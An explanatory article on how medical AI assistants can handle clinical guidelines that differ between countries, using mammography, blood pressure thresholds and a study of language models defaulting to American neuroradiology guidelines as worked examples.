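# How a medical AI assistant should act when clinical guidance differs between countries

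## Why medical guidance differs between countries, and three ways an assistant can respond

Medical AI assistants use language models to answer health questions from patients and clinicians. The same few assistants now serve users in nearly every country, but medical guidance is still largely national. Health authorities disagree about when to test and treat, regulators allow different drugs, and legislatures permit different kinds of care. An answer that is right in one country can be useless in another or put the user in legal danger.

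A 42-year-old woman with no symptoms and an average risk of breast cancer might ask whether she should start having mammograms. In the United States, the Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of outside experts that grades preventive care, recommended in 2024 that women have a mammogram every two years from age 40. Its *Breast Cancer* statement rates the net benefit between 40 and 74 as moderate. Canada's national task force declined that same year to lower its routine starting age, and the advocacy group Breast Cancer Canada protested that provinces across the country were already moving to 40. Guidance also differs within the United States. The American College of Physicians (ACP) used the same evidence reviews as the USPSTF, along with Canadian and European work, but reaffirmed a starting age of 50 in 2026, NEJM Clinician reports.

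### Advice, authorisation and law

The mammogram dispute is about advice, but countries also differ in which drugs companies may sell and what the law allows. These differences restrict people much more than differences in advice do.

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for care, issued by a professional society, a government health body or an international organisation such as the World Health Organization (WHO). *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper on medical AI, points out that guidelines do not bind American physicians professionally or legally. Following one may protect a physician against a malpractice claim, but departing from one does not by itself show malpractice. Recommendations can still have legal effects. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) explains that most US insurers must cover a service without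 charge if the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) grades it A or B. The B grade for mammograms from age 40 therefore also changed who pays for them.

A marketing authorisation is a regulator's permission to sell a drug for stated uses in its territory. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration grants it. It restricts how the manufacturer can market the drug but leaves doctors fairly free to prescribe it for other uses. Kaul and Khurshid cite figures showing that, in some fields, uses outside the official label make up 30 to 80 per cent of all medication use. However, ordinary pharmacies will not stock a drug that has no authorisation at all. The review *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* gives the example of MV140, a vaccine widely used in Europe but not approved in North America. Methenamine hippurate, another option for the same patients, is unavailable in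 Germany.

Laws determine what care people may give or receive and set penalties for violations. Legislatures and courts make these laws, often at the state or provincial level. A doctor may depart from a guideline for good clinical reasons, but a criminal statute usually doesn't allow such exceptions, and it can apply to a patient who acts on an assistant's answer. A person's jurisdiction is the country, state or province whose laws and health authorities apply to their care.

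### From evidence to a recommendation

Disagreements between guidelines are the hardest to interpret, because the panels on both sides can be competent. Many panels now use a common method, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). An international working group began developing it in 2000, according to *Ideometrics*. More than 100 organisations, including the WHO, have adopted it.

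A GRADE panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, then makes a strong or conditional (weak) recommendation for or against an intervention. In the current version of the method (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 7*), a recommendation is strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear. Low certainty leads to a conditional recommendation in all but special circumstances.

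Between the evidence and the recommendation comes a structured form, the evidence-to-decision framework, which Alonso-Coello, Oxman and colleagues (2016) describe in *GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks*. The panel first fixes its question: which patients, which intervention, compared with what, for which outcomes, in what setting and from whose perspective. A panel that takes the perspective of a whole population then works through 12 criteria:

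- the priority of the problem;
- the size of the desirable effects, the size of the undesirable effects, and the certainty of the evidence for both;
- how much patients value the outcomes, and how far they differ in this;
- the balance of desirable and undesirable effects;
- the cost, the certainty of the cost figures, and the cost-effectiveness;
- health equity, acceptability and feasibility.

In their worked example, the panel has to decide whether people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, should switch from the older blood thinner warfarin to a newer drug, dabigatran. The evidence comes from one large trial with a median follow-up of two years. Of every 1,000 patients on warfarin, 34 had a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body, and dabigatran reduced that number by 11. Deaths fell by 8 per 1,000, though the plausible range ran from 17 fewer to 1 more,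 and heart attacks rose by 4 per 1,000. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for most of these outcomes, because the warfarin group knew which drug they were taking. Patients on dabigatran also avoid the frequent blood tests that warfarin requires. Dabigatran would cost €30 million a year more than warfarin for 66,000 patients, or about €455 each.

The panel worked for a national health system. It suggested the switch only for patients whose blood remained poorly controlled even though they took their warfarin properly, and suggested that well-controlled patients stay on warfarin. Both recommendations were conditional. Alonso-Coello and colleagues add that a panel advising individual patients with good insurance might recommend the new drugs, because these patients would pay little and avoid the burden of warfarin. Both panels would be relying on the same trial, and neither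 would be making a mistake.

### Where competent panels part

Guidelines differ partly because panels have different perspectives and choose different studies. For recurrent urinary infections, the WikiGuidelines Group makes recommendations only where high-quality prospective data exist, while European and North American urology societies use expert opinion where such data are missing. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations*, which compares guidelines for Canada, the United Kingdom and a global audience, also points to expert judgement and the selection of evidence as causes. It considers cost and drug availability unlikely causes, since the relevant drugs were widely available and none of the panels had explicitly considered costs.

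Baseline risk, the chance of a bad outcome without the new treatment, varies between populations and changes the size of the benefit. The number of events a treatment prevents equals the baseline risk multiplied by one minus the relative risk. In the dabigatran trial, the relative risk for strokes and clots was 0.66, so the drug prevents 11 or 12 events per 1,000 at a baseline of 34 per 1,000, but would prevent only 3 or 4 at a baseline of 10. The price and side effects need not shrink in proportion, so a panel in the lower-risk country could reasonably decline to recommend the drug.

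Panels also have to weigh benefits against harms. Alonso-Coello and colleagues note that women in their forties may choose differently about mammography because some mind its harms and burden more than others do. A panel that sets one starting age for all of them has to choose a single weighting of benefits and harms, which is probably part of why the USPSTF and the ACP disagree.

Some guideline panels consider cost and others don't. The USPSTF has long excluded it from its grades, whereas England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), for example, has a duty to the national health budget. Panels that consider cost may also set different limits on how much to spend for the same benefit. A Norwegian analysis found dabigatran good value in 80 per cent of its simulations if the health system would pay €70,000 for an extra year of life in full health, but poor value overall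 at limits below €38,000. Two countries could therefore accept the analysis's figures and still disagree about the drug because their limits differ.

Available services matter too. Dabigatran is more attractive where patients cannot easily reach a clinic for blood tests. The review *International Clinical Practice Guidelines for Acute Deep Vein Thrombosis* warns that recommendations from rich health systems may not carry over to places with little rapid imaging or specialist follow-up. Some disagreements come from timing. Guidelines typically take years to write and are rarely revised, so one may predate a trial that changed the other. *Consistency of recommendations for pharmacotherapy of rheumatoid arthritis* lists timing among its reasons for poor agreement, and adds that panels with different grading methods can draw inconsistent recommendations from identical evidence.

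Governments can also influence recommendations. The USPSTF's *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) on breast screening describes the panel's recommendations as independent of the US government. In 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed the panel's two vice chairs and nearly four months later, in September, appointed eight new members, as Gleeson (2026) reported in *Kennedy appoints 8 new US Preventive Services Task Force members*. According to Stein (2026), in *Doctors raise concerns about views and experience of members*, the new members are specialists, whereas earlier members were experts in prevention and general medicine, and the change alarmed many doctors. When the panel met in November, some members said that health department officials had edited a recommendation on cervical cancer screening and removed references to race and ethnicity. The members were told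 that the changes were editorial, but they disagreed. As AcademyHealth points out, the public cannot judge the edits without seeing the original text. American and foreign advice may now differ because of government influence that does not appear on an evidence-to-decision form.

### Borrowing another country's guideline

Writing a guideline from scratch takes time, money and expertise that many health systems lack, so panels often start from a foreign one. GRADE has a procedure for this called GRADE-ADOLOPMENT (adoption, adaptation and development). The local panel starts with the source panel's evidence and its judgement on each criterion, then checks whether those judgements hold locally. If they do, the panel adopts the recommendation. Otherwise, it revises the judgements, changes the recommendation where necessary and records its reasons. Where no suitable source exists, the panel writes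 a new recommendation.

*Contextual differences considered in the Tunisian ADOLOPMENT of the European guidelines* (Kahale, Ouertatani et al., 2021) describes how this procedure was followed in Tunisia. Twelve local experts worked from the European guideline on breast cancer screening. They dropped three of its nine questions, which were about a type of scan that Tunisia does not use for screening. They also replaced the population perspective with an individual one, because Tunisia had no organised mammography programme. Breast cancer was less common there than in the European data but had a higher death rate, and the panel considered the overall risk of dying from it similar.

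The Tunisian panel left five of the six remaining recommendations unchanged. The sixth concerned extra ultrasound screening for women with dense breasts. The European panel had conditionally advised against it, but the Tunisian panel, which rated equity and feasibility more favourably, made a conditional recommendation for either option. For each of the five unchanged recommendations, the Tunisian panel still changed between two and four of the European judgements. Agreement between two guidelines is therefore weak evidence that the panels behind them agree about costs, services or values.

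The organisers showed the panel the European evidence and judgements but withheld the final recommendations, so that the panel would draw its own conclusions. In earlier projects the team had withheld the judgements as well.

An assistant that has only a European guideline and a question from Tunisia faces a similar task, but with several disadvantages. It usually receives the foreign conclusion along with the evidence. It has seconds to respond, while the Tunisian panel had three months. Local facts may also be missing altogether. The panel found little published evidence on patients' values or costs and relied mainly on its members' expertise.

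### How a model comes to have a default country

If a language model has no instruction about countries, the guidance it gives depends largely on its training text. A language model is a program with many adjustable values, often billions. During training, it computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) at each point in an enormous collection of text. The training procedure then adjusts the values to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the text.

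Suppose that 90 of every 100 passages about a first mammogram give the age as 40, and 10 give it as 50. If a question contains no clue to the country, a model that fits this text well will assign a probability of about 0.9 to 40. An assistant that always outputs the most probable word will then answer 40 every time. A clue such as the name of a city shifts the probabilities only if the training text included enough passages from that country for the model to learn the difference.

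Kaul and Khurshid found that most medical models are built on general models whose training text came mainly from the web. A large country that publishes a great deal in English accounts for far more of the web than Tunisia does. Its guidance can therefore become the default that the model applies when nobody has said where the user is. Experiments on requests for brain and spine scans have found such a default to American guidelines. Developers later train the model on sample answers and ratings, which can strengthen or weaken the default.

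Retrieval is a partial remedy. A search program finds passages in a document collection or on the web and adds them to the question before the model answers, so the answer can rest on a current local guideline. AMIE, a research system from Google, retrieves only clinical guidelines when it plans treatment, and cites them. But a collection of mostly American documents will return mostly American passages, so the answer may still default to American guidance. A search can also return old documents in place of newer ones. Kaul and Khurshid describe a treatment plan from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, that relied on guidelines from 2018 and left out newer ones.

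### Three policies

A developer who does not want to leave the matter to the training text can choose among three policies.

1. Follow the user's jurisdiction. The assistant answers according to the guidelines, marketing authorisations and laws that apply where the user will receive care.
2. Follow international consensus. The assistant gives the position that international bodies such as the WHO share with most national authorities, where there is one.
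3. Disclose the disagreement. The assistant tells the user that authorities disagree, which authority holds which position and, if the reason is known, why.

Following the guidance in the user's jurisdiction has the strongest practical case, because the user's doctor, pharmacy and insurer all work within local rules, and a local panel may already have weighed local risks, costs and services. But the assistant then passes on any flaws in that guidance, including outdated evidence and political edits. It also has to work out where the user is, often from little more than the language of the question. And guidance may conflict within a jurisdiction, as in the American dispute over mammograms.

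Following international consensus protects users against the errors of any single authority, and the assistant can do it without knowing the user's location. But often there is no consensus, as in the case of the 42-year-old woman. Where one exists, it may favour a drug or scan that the user cannot get.

Disclosure is the most honest course when informed experts differ, and it leaves the decision with the person who will live with the result. But it can also leave a worried patient with two answers and no way to choose between them, or make a fringe position seem as credible as a well-supported one. Saying only that experts differ helps very little, so the assistant should explain why they differ where it can. *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* offers a usable method, which is to compare the questions that the two panels asked and, if these match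 entirely, to look for the cause among the evidence-to-decision criteria.

Combining the policies is easier than choosing one. An assistant could give the local recommendation first, mention a disagreement when it might change what the user does, and use international consensus where the jurisdiction has no guidance. In every case, it would also state any legal limits and whether the drug is sold locally.

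GRADE's definitions of recommendation strength may help an assistant decide when to disclose that guidance differs. The table in *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* defines a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all informed people would follow. A substantial number would decline a conditional recommendation, and the clinician should take time to help the patient choose. An assistant could state a strong local recommendation plainly and present a conditional one as a choice. This rule doesn't work when two authorities make opposing strong recommendations, and the user probably needs to hear both.

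Patients and clinicians may also need different answers to the same question. The review of guidelines on deep vein thrombosis advises clinicians to check for evidence newer than the older guideline, consider the methods behind each recommendation, and then consider the individual patient. Few patients can do the first two, and most want to know what to do next and whom to ask. An American woman of 42 might need to hear that the national task force recommends screening from 40, that her insurer will probably cover it, and that a major physicians' society would wait until 50, so it is worth discussing with her doctor how she feels about false alarms. Her doctor might want the B grade, the dates of both documents and the modelling behind the lower age.

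## Blood pressure: the same reading, different diagnoses

Guidelines on blood pressure are easy to compare because they differ in only a handful of numbers. A reading gives the systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and the lower diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Suppose a 55-year-old woman who takes no blood pressure drugs has clinic readings averaging 134/84 over several visits. She asks an assistant whether she has high blood pressure (hypertension) and needs tablets.

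### Five guidelines on one reading

In the United States she has stage 1 hypertension. The *Guideline for the Prevention, Detection, Evaluation and Management of High Blood Pressure in Adults* (Jones, Ferdinand and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for diagnosis at 130 systolic or 80 diastolic. At her level, it recommends starting drugs immediately only for people with cardiovascular disease, diabetes or chronic kidney disease, or with a 10-year risk of cardiovascular events of at least 7.5 per cent on the PREVENT calculator. Everyone else first tries to lower their blood pressure through diet, exercise and other habits for three to six months, and starts drugs if it stays at 130/80 or above.

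The European Society of Cardiology's *Key take aways* (2024) keep the threshold for diagnosing hypertension at 140/90 but add a category of "elevated" blood pressure, from 120/70 up to that threshold. *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape*, a comparison of recent guidelines, gives the European rule for drug treatment. A patient at 134/84 starts medication if three months of lifestyle changes have not worked and she also has either a condition such as cardiovascular disease or diabetes, or a 10-year cardiovascular risk above 10 per cent on SCORE2, the European calculator.

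In England she has no diagnosis. NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) requires 140/90 in the clinic and an average of at least 135/85 at home or on a monitor worn through the day. Until February 2026, the guideline offered people below the threshold little beyond another measurement within five years, or sooner if they were close to it. That month, NICE added advice on healthy living for people with raised pressure but no diagnosis, according to its *Update information*.

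The Japanese Society of Hypertension also diagnoses from 140/90 and calls her reading elevated. *Initiatives of the Japanese Society of Hypertension*, a set of slides by Arima (February 2026), gives a single treatment target of below 130/80 and advises stronger lifestyle measures for people at her level whose risk is low or moderate. The wording implies that people at high risk may need drugs to reach the target. The Japanese Society of Nephrology adopted the same target in its June 2026 statement on blood pressure in chronic kidney disease, so that doctors would not be confused by two standards.

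The WHO's 2021 guideline on drug treatment recommends starting drugs at 140/90, or at a systolic pressure of 130 for people who already have cardiovascular disease. It also recommends starting at 130 for people with diabetes, kidney disease or a high cardiovascular risk, but that recommendation is conditional.

| | Label at 134/84 | Drugs if her risk is low | Drugs if her risk is high | Target on treatment |
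|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stage 1 hypertension | After 3–6 months, if still 130/80 or above | Now | Below 130/80 |
| Europe | Elevated blood pressure | No | After 3 months of lifestyle changes | Systolic 120–129 |
| England | No hypertension | No | No, with rare exceptions | Below 140/90 |
| Japan | Elevated blood pressure | Lifestyle measures | Implied if lifestyle changes fall short | Below 130/80 |
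| WHO | Below the line for hypertension | No | Yes | Below 140/90; systolic below 130 at high risk |

In England, the exceptions are people whose kidneys leak a lot of protein into the urine. Their target is below 130/80. The American panel also encourages patients to lower their systolic pressure further, to below 120, according to the American Medical Association's *New BP guideline*.

### Her risk matters more than the label

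If her risk is low, the panels disagree more about what to call her reading than about what she should do now. All the national and European guidelines recommend that she change her habits and monitor her blood pressure. A commentary by European kidney specialists on the American guideline similarly concludes that guidelines mostly agree on who should receive drugs and on a target below 130/80, but differ on terminology, on people at lower risk and on whether to aim below 120. Her treatment would differ later. If her reading is still 134/84 after six months, an American doctor following the guideline would prescribe a drug, and a European one would not.

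If her risk is high, the labels stay the same but the treatments change. American and European doctors would both recommend drugs, about three months apart, and the WHO would support them, but English guidance would not recommend drugs. The English rule drew criticism for this soon after NICE adopted it. A commentary in Medical Brief, a medical news service, compared a patient with a systolic pressure of 138 and a 10-year risk of 20 per cent, whom NICE would not treat, with one who had a pressure of 142 and a risk of 10 per cent, whom it would. The first patient would probably gain about twice as much from treatment.

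The arithmetic supports the critics on this point. Jones and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 48 trials with 344,716 participants, in which each 5 mmHg reduction in systolic pressure lowered the relative risk of cardiovascular events by about 9 per cent in people without existing disease. If that effect held for ten years, treatment would prevent about 4 events among 1,000 women with a baseline risk of 4 per cent (40 × 0.09), and about 11 among 1,000 women with a baseline risk of 12 per cent.

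An assistant that uses a risk score must also track which calculator produced it. Jones and colleagues treat 7.5 per cent on PREVENT as roughly equal to 10 per cent on the previous American calculator and 15 per cent on the older Framingham score. NICE uses a British tool, QRISK, and the European Society of Cardiology uses SCORE2. An American patient with a score of 8 per cent would therefore be above her country's threshold if the score came from PREVENT, but well below it if it came from Framingham.

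### The trials that the panels share

The evidence for lower targets comes largely from one American trial. The Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over who had a systolic pressure of at least 130 and a high cardiovascular risk. It assigned them to a systolic target below 120 (intensive) or below 140 (standard). The rate of major cardiovascular events was 1.65 per cent a year in the intensive group and 2.19 per cent in the standard group, a reduction of about a quarter.

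Later trials also found fewer events with lower systolic targets. STEP, in China, compared a target of 110 to 130 with one of 130 to 150 in people aged 60 to 80. ESPRIT tested a target below 120 in 11,255 patients, many of them with diabetes or a past stroke. Events in ESPRIT fell by 12 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 22 per cent.

The panels disagree partly about what a SPRINT reading means. The trial's staff used automated devices that waited before measuring, while the patient rested alone. NICE's *Rationale and impact* notes that British clinics do not usually measure this way and that the method would give lower readings than routine practice. A patient who measured 120 in the trial might have measured noticeably higher in an ordinary clinic, so a doctor who aimed for 120 with ordinary readings would treat more aggressively than the trial did.

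The NICE committee also had reservations because many participants already had cardiovascular or kidney disease and were on treatment when they joined, and because the intensive group had more injuries from falls and more acute kidney damage. It kept its target at 140/90. In 2022 NICE reviewed targets for people with cardiovascular disease and found no consistent benefit from going lower, but it did not review the evidence for everyone else. The English target for someone like the woman in the example therefore still rests on a 2019 reading of the evidence, which predates the STEP and ESPRIT results.

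The European Society of Cardiology drew the opposite conclusion from the newer trials. Its earlier guidelines let doctors opt in to intensive treatment, but *2024 ESC Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Management of Elevated Blood Pressure* recommends a target of 120 to 129 for most patients unless they cannot tolerate it. The American panel based its threshold for drugs directly on SPRINT, choosing a 7.5 per cent risk on PREVENT because it matches the risk score that the trial used for entry.

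None of these trials settles what to do for a woman at low risk. About three-quarters of SPRINT's participants had a Framingham risk of at least 15 per cent, and in STEP only the participants above that level benefited. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data on low-risk people are limited, and for this group they rely on PREVER-Prevention. That trial compared a diuretic with a placebo and found that the diuretic kept more people from reaching 140/90 and reduced thickening of the heart muscle. These are reasonable signs of benefit, but neither is a reduction in heart attacks or strokes. The panel still gives the recommendation its strongest rating.

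Japan's label rests mainly on practical concerns. One of the guideline's organisers told Radio Nikkei that lowering the threshold for hypertension would disrupt health check-ups and insured care, so the society would wait for wider public agreement. The organiser also said that people between 130/80 and 140/90 have about twice as many strokes and heart attacks as those around 120/80, and that doctors must not neglect them. An assistant would therefore be wrong to take the Japanese label to mean "no extra risk".

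### One question under three policies

Suppose that the woman lives in England and has a low risk. An assistant that follows her jurisdiction could answer:

> In England, high blood pressure starts at 140/90 in a clinic, so 134/84 doesn't count as high and you don't need tablets for it. It is close to that threshold, though, so it's worth cutting down on salt, exercising regularly and having it checked again in a few months.

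An assistant that follows international consensus could answer:

> Most health authorities diagnose high blood pressure at 140/90 or above, so yours is above ideal but not high. Unless you have heart disease, diabetes, kidney disease or a high overall risk, the usual advice is to cut down on salt, exercise regularly and have your blood pressure checked again in a few months.

And one that discloses the disagreement:

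American guidelines call this reading stage 1 hypertension and recommend tablets if it stays at 130/80 or above after three to six months of healthier habits. European and Japanese guidelines call it elevated, and English guidance doesn't count it as high blood pressure. All of them recommend starting with less salt, regular exercise and blood pressure monitoring.

All three are accurate for her. The first is the most useful because it matches what her doctor will probably say and answers both of her questions in about 50 words. The second is just as short but leaves her to work out whether "most authorities" includes her own. Disclosure uses a third more words, mostly names that don't affect what she does this month.

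If the assistant has the wrong country, the order of the three answers changes, and only the third is still right. With the first, the assistant would tell a woman in Chicago that she doesn't have a condition her doctor has just diagnosed. The second would have nearly the same effect because it leaves out the American position.

Now suppose that the English woman had a heart attack two years ago. The first answer still reports English guidance correctly, but it omits that American, European and WHO guidelines would all recommend treating her blood pressure at this level. The second answer would need to recommend drugs that her own guideline does not support based on this reading alone, though she may well be taking some of them for her heart already. A better answer would give the English position and add one sentence saying that several other authorities advise treatment for people with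 heart disease and blood pressure like hers, so it is worth asking her doctor. Her doctor is free to treat her, because NICE states that applying its guideline is not mandatory.

After a stroke, she would find different blood pressure targets even within the UK. NICE notes that the Royal College of Physicians' stroke guideline recommends a lower target than its own.

Whichever policy it follows, the assistant should ask where she took the reading. NICE's thresholds are 5 mmHg lower for home readings than for clinic readings. A home average of 134/84 would still be too low for a diagnosis in England, but only by 1 mmHg, and the Japanese home target is below 125/75.

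### Which consensus?

The second policy is hard to apply because a developer has to choose a document. The WHO guideline is the obvious candidate, but the WHO wrote it to help health systems decide when to start drugs, which to use and who can prescribe them, including in places with few doctors and little laboratory testing. A simple threshold of 140/90 suits that purpose, but the WHO did not intend it to reassure a woman at 134/84 that she can ignore her blood pressure.

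Richer countries have also deliberately moved away from WHO guidelines. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* reports that European authorities used guidelines from the WHO and the International Society of Hypertension until 2003, then wrote their own for a population with more elderly people, higher incomes and better access to care.

An instruction to "follow international consensus" could mean following the WHO or following the majority of guidelines. Both methods put the threshold for diagnosis at 140/90, since only the American panel sets it lower, but they give different treatment targets. For a low-risk patient on treatment, the WHO and NICE accept anything below 140/90, while the American, European and Japanese panels want the systolic pressure below 130. The instruction would therefore not settle this patient's target unless the developer also said whether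 to follow the WHO or the majority.

### When to mention the difference

A practical test is whether the difference changes what the user should do, which the assistant can check by comparing her next step under each authority. For the low-risk woman in England, the steps are the same, so the local answer is enough. The difference is worth explaining if she has already been given both answers, for example because a doctor in Boston diagnosed hypertension and a doctor in London told her that she doesn't have it. The assistant can then say in one sentence that the two countries use different thresholds and that her health has not changed.

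At her first visit, an American woman at low risk needs only the US plan. If her blood pressure is still 134/84 six months later and her doctor suggests a daily tablet, perhaps for decades, the assistant should tell her that European guidelines would not recommend it at her level of risk. It should also tell her that the evidence for people like her is limited, though she may still choose to take the tablet.

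The difference matters most for someone already on treatment. At 134/84, a low-risk patient in England has reached her target and can continue her current treatment. In the United States, Europe or Japan, she would still be above target, and her doctor may want to raise the dose or add a second drug. If she moves between these countries or asks whether her treatment is working, the assistant should tell her about both targets and about side effects, such as dizziness, that would be a reason not to lower her blood pressure further.

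## Brain and spine scans: models that default to American guidelines

The sample answers about blood pressure assumed that an assistant can recall English guidance without confusing it with American guidance. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, a study led from Lille University Hospital in France, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on requests for brain and spine scans. They gave models questions on which an American professional society and a foreign one disagree, then checked which society's advice the answers matched.

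### Thirty questions with two right answers

Two neuroradiologists reviewed hospital cases for situations in which two societies' published recommendations conflict on whether to scan, which type of scan to use, when to do it or which technical protocol to follow. They considered only guidelines in English or French and found 30, from 18 societies in the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Europe. From these they wrote 30 vignettes (short invented patient descriptions), in each of which an American recommendation conflicts with one from elsewhere.

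Brain death was one of the topics. Bazerbachi (2026) explains the conflict between French and American rules in *Le centrisme américain dans la capacité des grands modèles de langage*, a medical thesis on the same experiment. French law requires a confirmatory test, either a CT scan of the brain's blood vessels or a recording of the brain's electrical activity, even when doctors have already made the diagnosis at the bedside. American rules call for a test only when the bedside examination is inconclusive, and they list different tests, such as an ultrasound of the brain's arteries.

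The team chose models from three continents: o3 from OpenAI in the United States, Mistral Large from Mistral AI in France, and R1 from DeepSeek in China. In March and April 2025, they gave each model the vignettes without mentioning any guideline, first in English and then in French. They also told each model to answer using a named guideline, such as the New Orleans Head CT Criteria. Each model answered every vignette once with the American guideline named and once with the foreign one. These runs produced 60 answers.

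Two neuroradiologists marked the answers independently and agreed on 93 per cent of their ratings. They failed any answer that proposed a wrong or invented scan. DeepSeek, for example, suggested a "PERRIA scintigraphy" for brain death, which does not exist.

### A default when nobody names a guideline

When the prompt didn't name a guideline, all three models matched the American recommendation in 27 of the 30 English vignettes. For the French vignettes, o3 matched it in 26, DeepSeek in 25 and Mistral in 24. A second run a day later gave consistent results.

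Thirty vignettes are enough to establish the direction of the preference. A model that chose between the two recommendations by tossing a coin would have about a four in a million chance of picking the American one 27 or more times. The size of the preference is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 96 per cent for how often the American recommendation is chosen.

These answers show a default country, but the models did not ignore an instruction, because the English prompts named no country. The foreign recommendation was therefore no more correct, and a doctor in Boston would be satisfied with 27 out of 30. The problem is that a doctor in Lille who typed the same question would get the same answer. An assistant that follows the user's jurisdiction would need to ask where the patient is, and one that discloses disagreement would give both recommendations.

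The French prompts are a weaker test than they seem. A question in French suggests that the user may be in France, but it gives no reason to prefer a British or Canadian guideline, and the 30 vignettes include conflicts involving both. Only the vignettes that set a French guideline against an American one could fairly be expected to get different answers in French, and the published totals don't separate them from the rest.

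The 90 per cent figure also does not measure how often a model gives unsuitable advice in practice, because the team excluded every question on which guidelines agree. If societies disagreed on one imaging question in ten, a model with this default would give American advice that conflicts with local guidance on about nine questions in a hundred. The real share of conflicting questions is unknown. Bazerbachi and colleagues acknowledge that neuroradiology has unusually many guidelines, some contradictory, and that the effect might be smaller in specialties with more uniform standards.

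### A failure when the user names one

The models followed the guideline named in the prompt in 77 to 87 per cent of cases when it was American, but in only 30 to 37 per cent when it came from elsewhere. Failing to follow a named guideline is a more serious fault than defaulting to American ones, because the user has said which guidance applies. It would be a fault under any of the three policies.

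The team then tried two remedies, which were to switch on web search and to attach the complete guideline as a PDF file.

| Correct answers out of 30 | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American guideline, name only | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Other guideline, name only | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| American guideline, web search | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Other guideline, web search | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| American guideline, attached | 30 | 28 | 28 |
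| Other guideline, attached | 27 | 24 | 26 |

Web search more than doubled the score on foreign guidelines for o3 and Mistral. DeepSeek got six more answers right, which the paper does not count as an improvement, presumably because a change that small could be chance. Attaching the guideline worked best. The abstract reports accuracy above 90 per cent for all models with the guideline attached, but the detailed results give 95 per cent for o3, exactly 90 for DeepSeek and 86.7 for Mistral.

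The models probably failed because they could not recall what the foreign guidelines recommend. Most of the failures disappeared when the models received the guideline documents, whereas a model that knew the French recommendation but preferred the American one should have kept failing. Bazerbachi and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors occurred because the chat services read some PDF files badly or the models missed the relevant passage in a long text.

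The models had some difficulty even with American guidelines. o3 gave the American recommendation 27 times without any instruction and 23 times when the prompt named the American guideline. The difference is small, but it would make sense if models have learned American practice in general without reliably learning which document recommends what.

The team sent the plain questions through the companies' programming interfaces but ran the search and attachment tests on the companies' public chat websites. A website may add its own instructions or use a different version of the model, which could account for part of the gain. With the document attached, the remaining gaps between American and foreign guidelines were not statistically significant, but 30 answers per group are too few to rule out a modest gap.

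The team later tested MedGemma 1.5, a small model for medical text and images that Google released in January 2026, and it did worse. With no guideline named, it gave the American recommendation in 19 of the 30 English vignettes, the foreign one in none, and a wrong answer in the other 11. When the prompt named a guideline, it followed 15 of the American ones and 1 of the foreign ones in English, and 16 and 5 in French. MedGemma has 4 billion adjustable values, against 671 billion for DeepSeek R1, so its size may explain the errors better than its medical training does. The team could not try the two remedies on it because it has no built-in web search and cannot read PDF files.

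All three general models are now well out of date, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current assistants perform. The gap has persisted, however. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points higher on American versions of 731 paired questions than on international versions.

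### How a reasonable scan can disrupt local care

For a suspected stroke caused by a blocked artery, France's health authority recommends a brain MRI, which is the most sensitive test. The American College of Radiology recommends a CT scan without contrast dye, a test that is easier to get. Bazerbachi explains that doctors in the two countries use the scan for different purposes. French doctors usually need an MRI to confirm the stroke before they start treatment. American doctors mainly want to exclude other causes, above all bleeding, as fast as possible so they can give a clot-dissolving drug.

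Suppose an emergency doctor in Lille takes an assistant's advice and orders the CT. It can rule out bleeding, but the stroke team may still want the MRI it normally uses to decide on treatment. The patient then has two scans, is exposed to radiation from the CT and waits longer for urgent treatment. In an American hospital with no MRI scanner free at night, the French recommendation could cause a similar delay. Either scan is a reasonable choice, but hospitals organise their staffing, equipment and next steps around the one that is standard locally.

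A doctor in France who followed American rules on brain death would omit a test that French law requires. Bazerbachi and colleagues note that in malpractice cases, French courts ask what a reasonable clinician working in France would have done.

Following the local guideline does not guarantee a better result for the patient. The study measured only whether answers matched guidelines, and its authors mention early evidence from Penda Health, a clinic network in Kenya, that support from a language model can reduce diagnostic errors even without strict adherence to local guidelines. But that is a better argument for questioning a local guideline in advance than for departing from it during an emergency. If the assistant doesn't know where the doctor works, it shouldn't hold up the answer with a question about location. It could reply:

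> French guidance starts with an MRI, and American guidance with a CT scan without contrast. It's best to follow your hospital's stroke protocol and not delay the scan to settle the difference.

### Where the American default comes from

Bazerbachi and colleagues say the main cause is "almost certainly" an imbalance in the training text. About 93 per cent of the text used to train an earlier GPT model was in English, and American sources dominate medical writing in English. In a set of 77 lung cancer guidelines, American research received 30.6 per cent of the citations, while no other country reached 15 per cent, even in its own guidelines. The French and Chinese models also preferred American guidelines, which suggests that the preference comes from text that all developers use rather than from decisions by American engineers.

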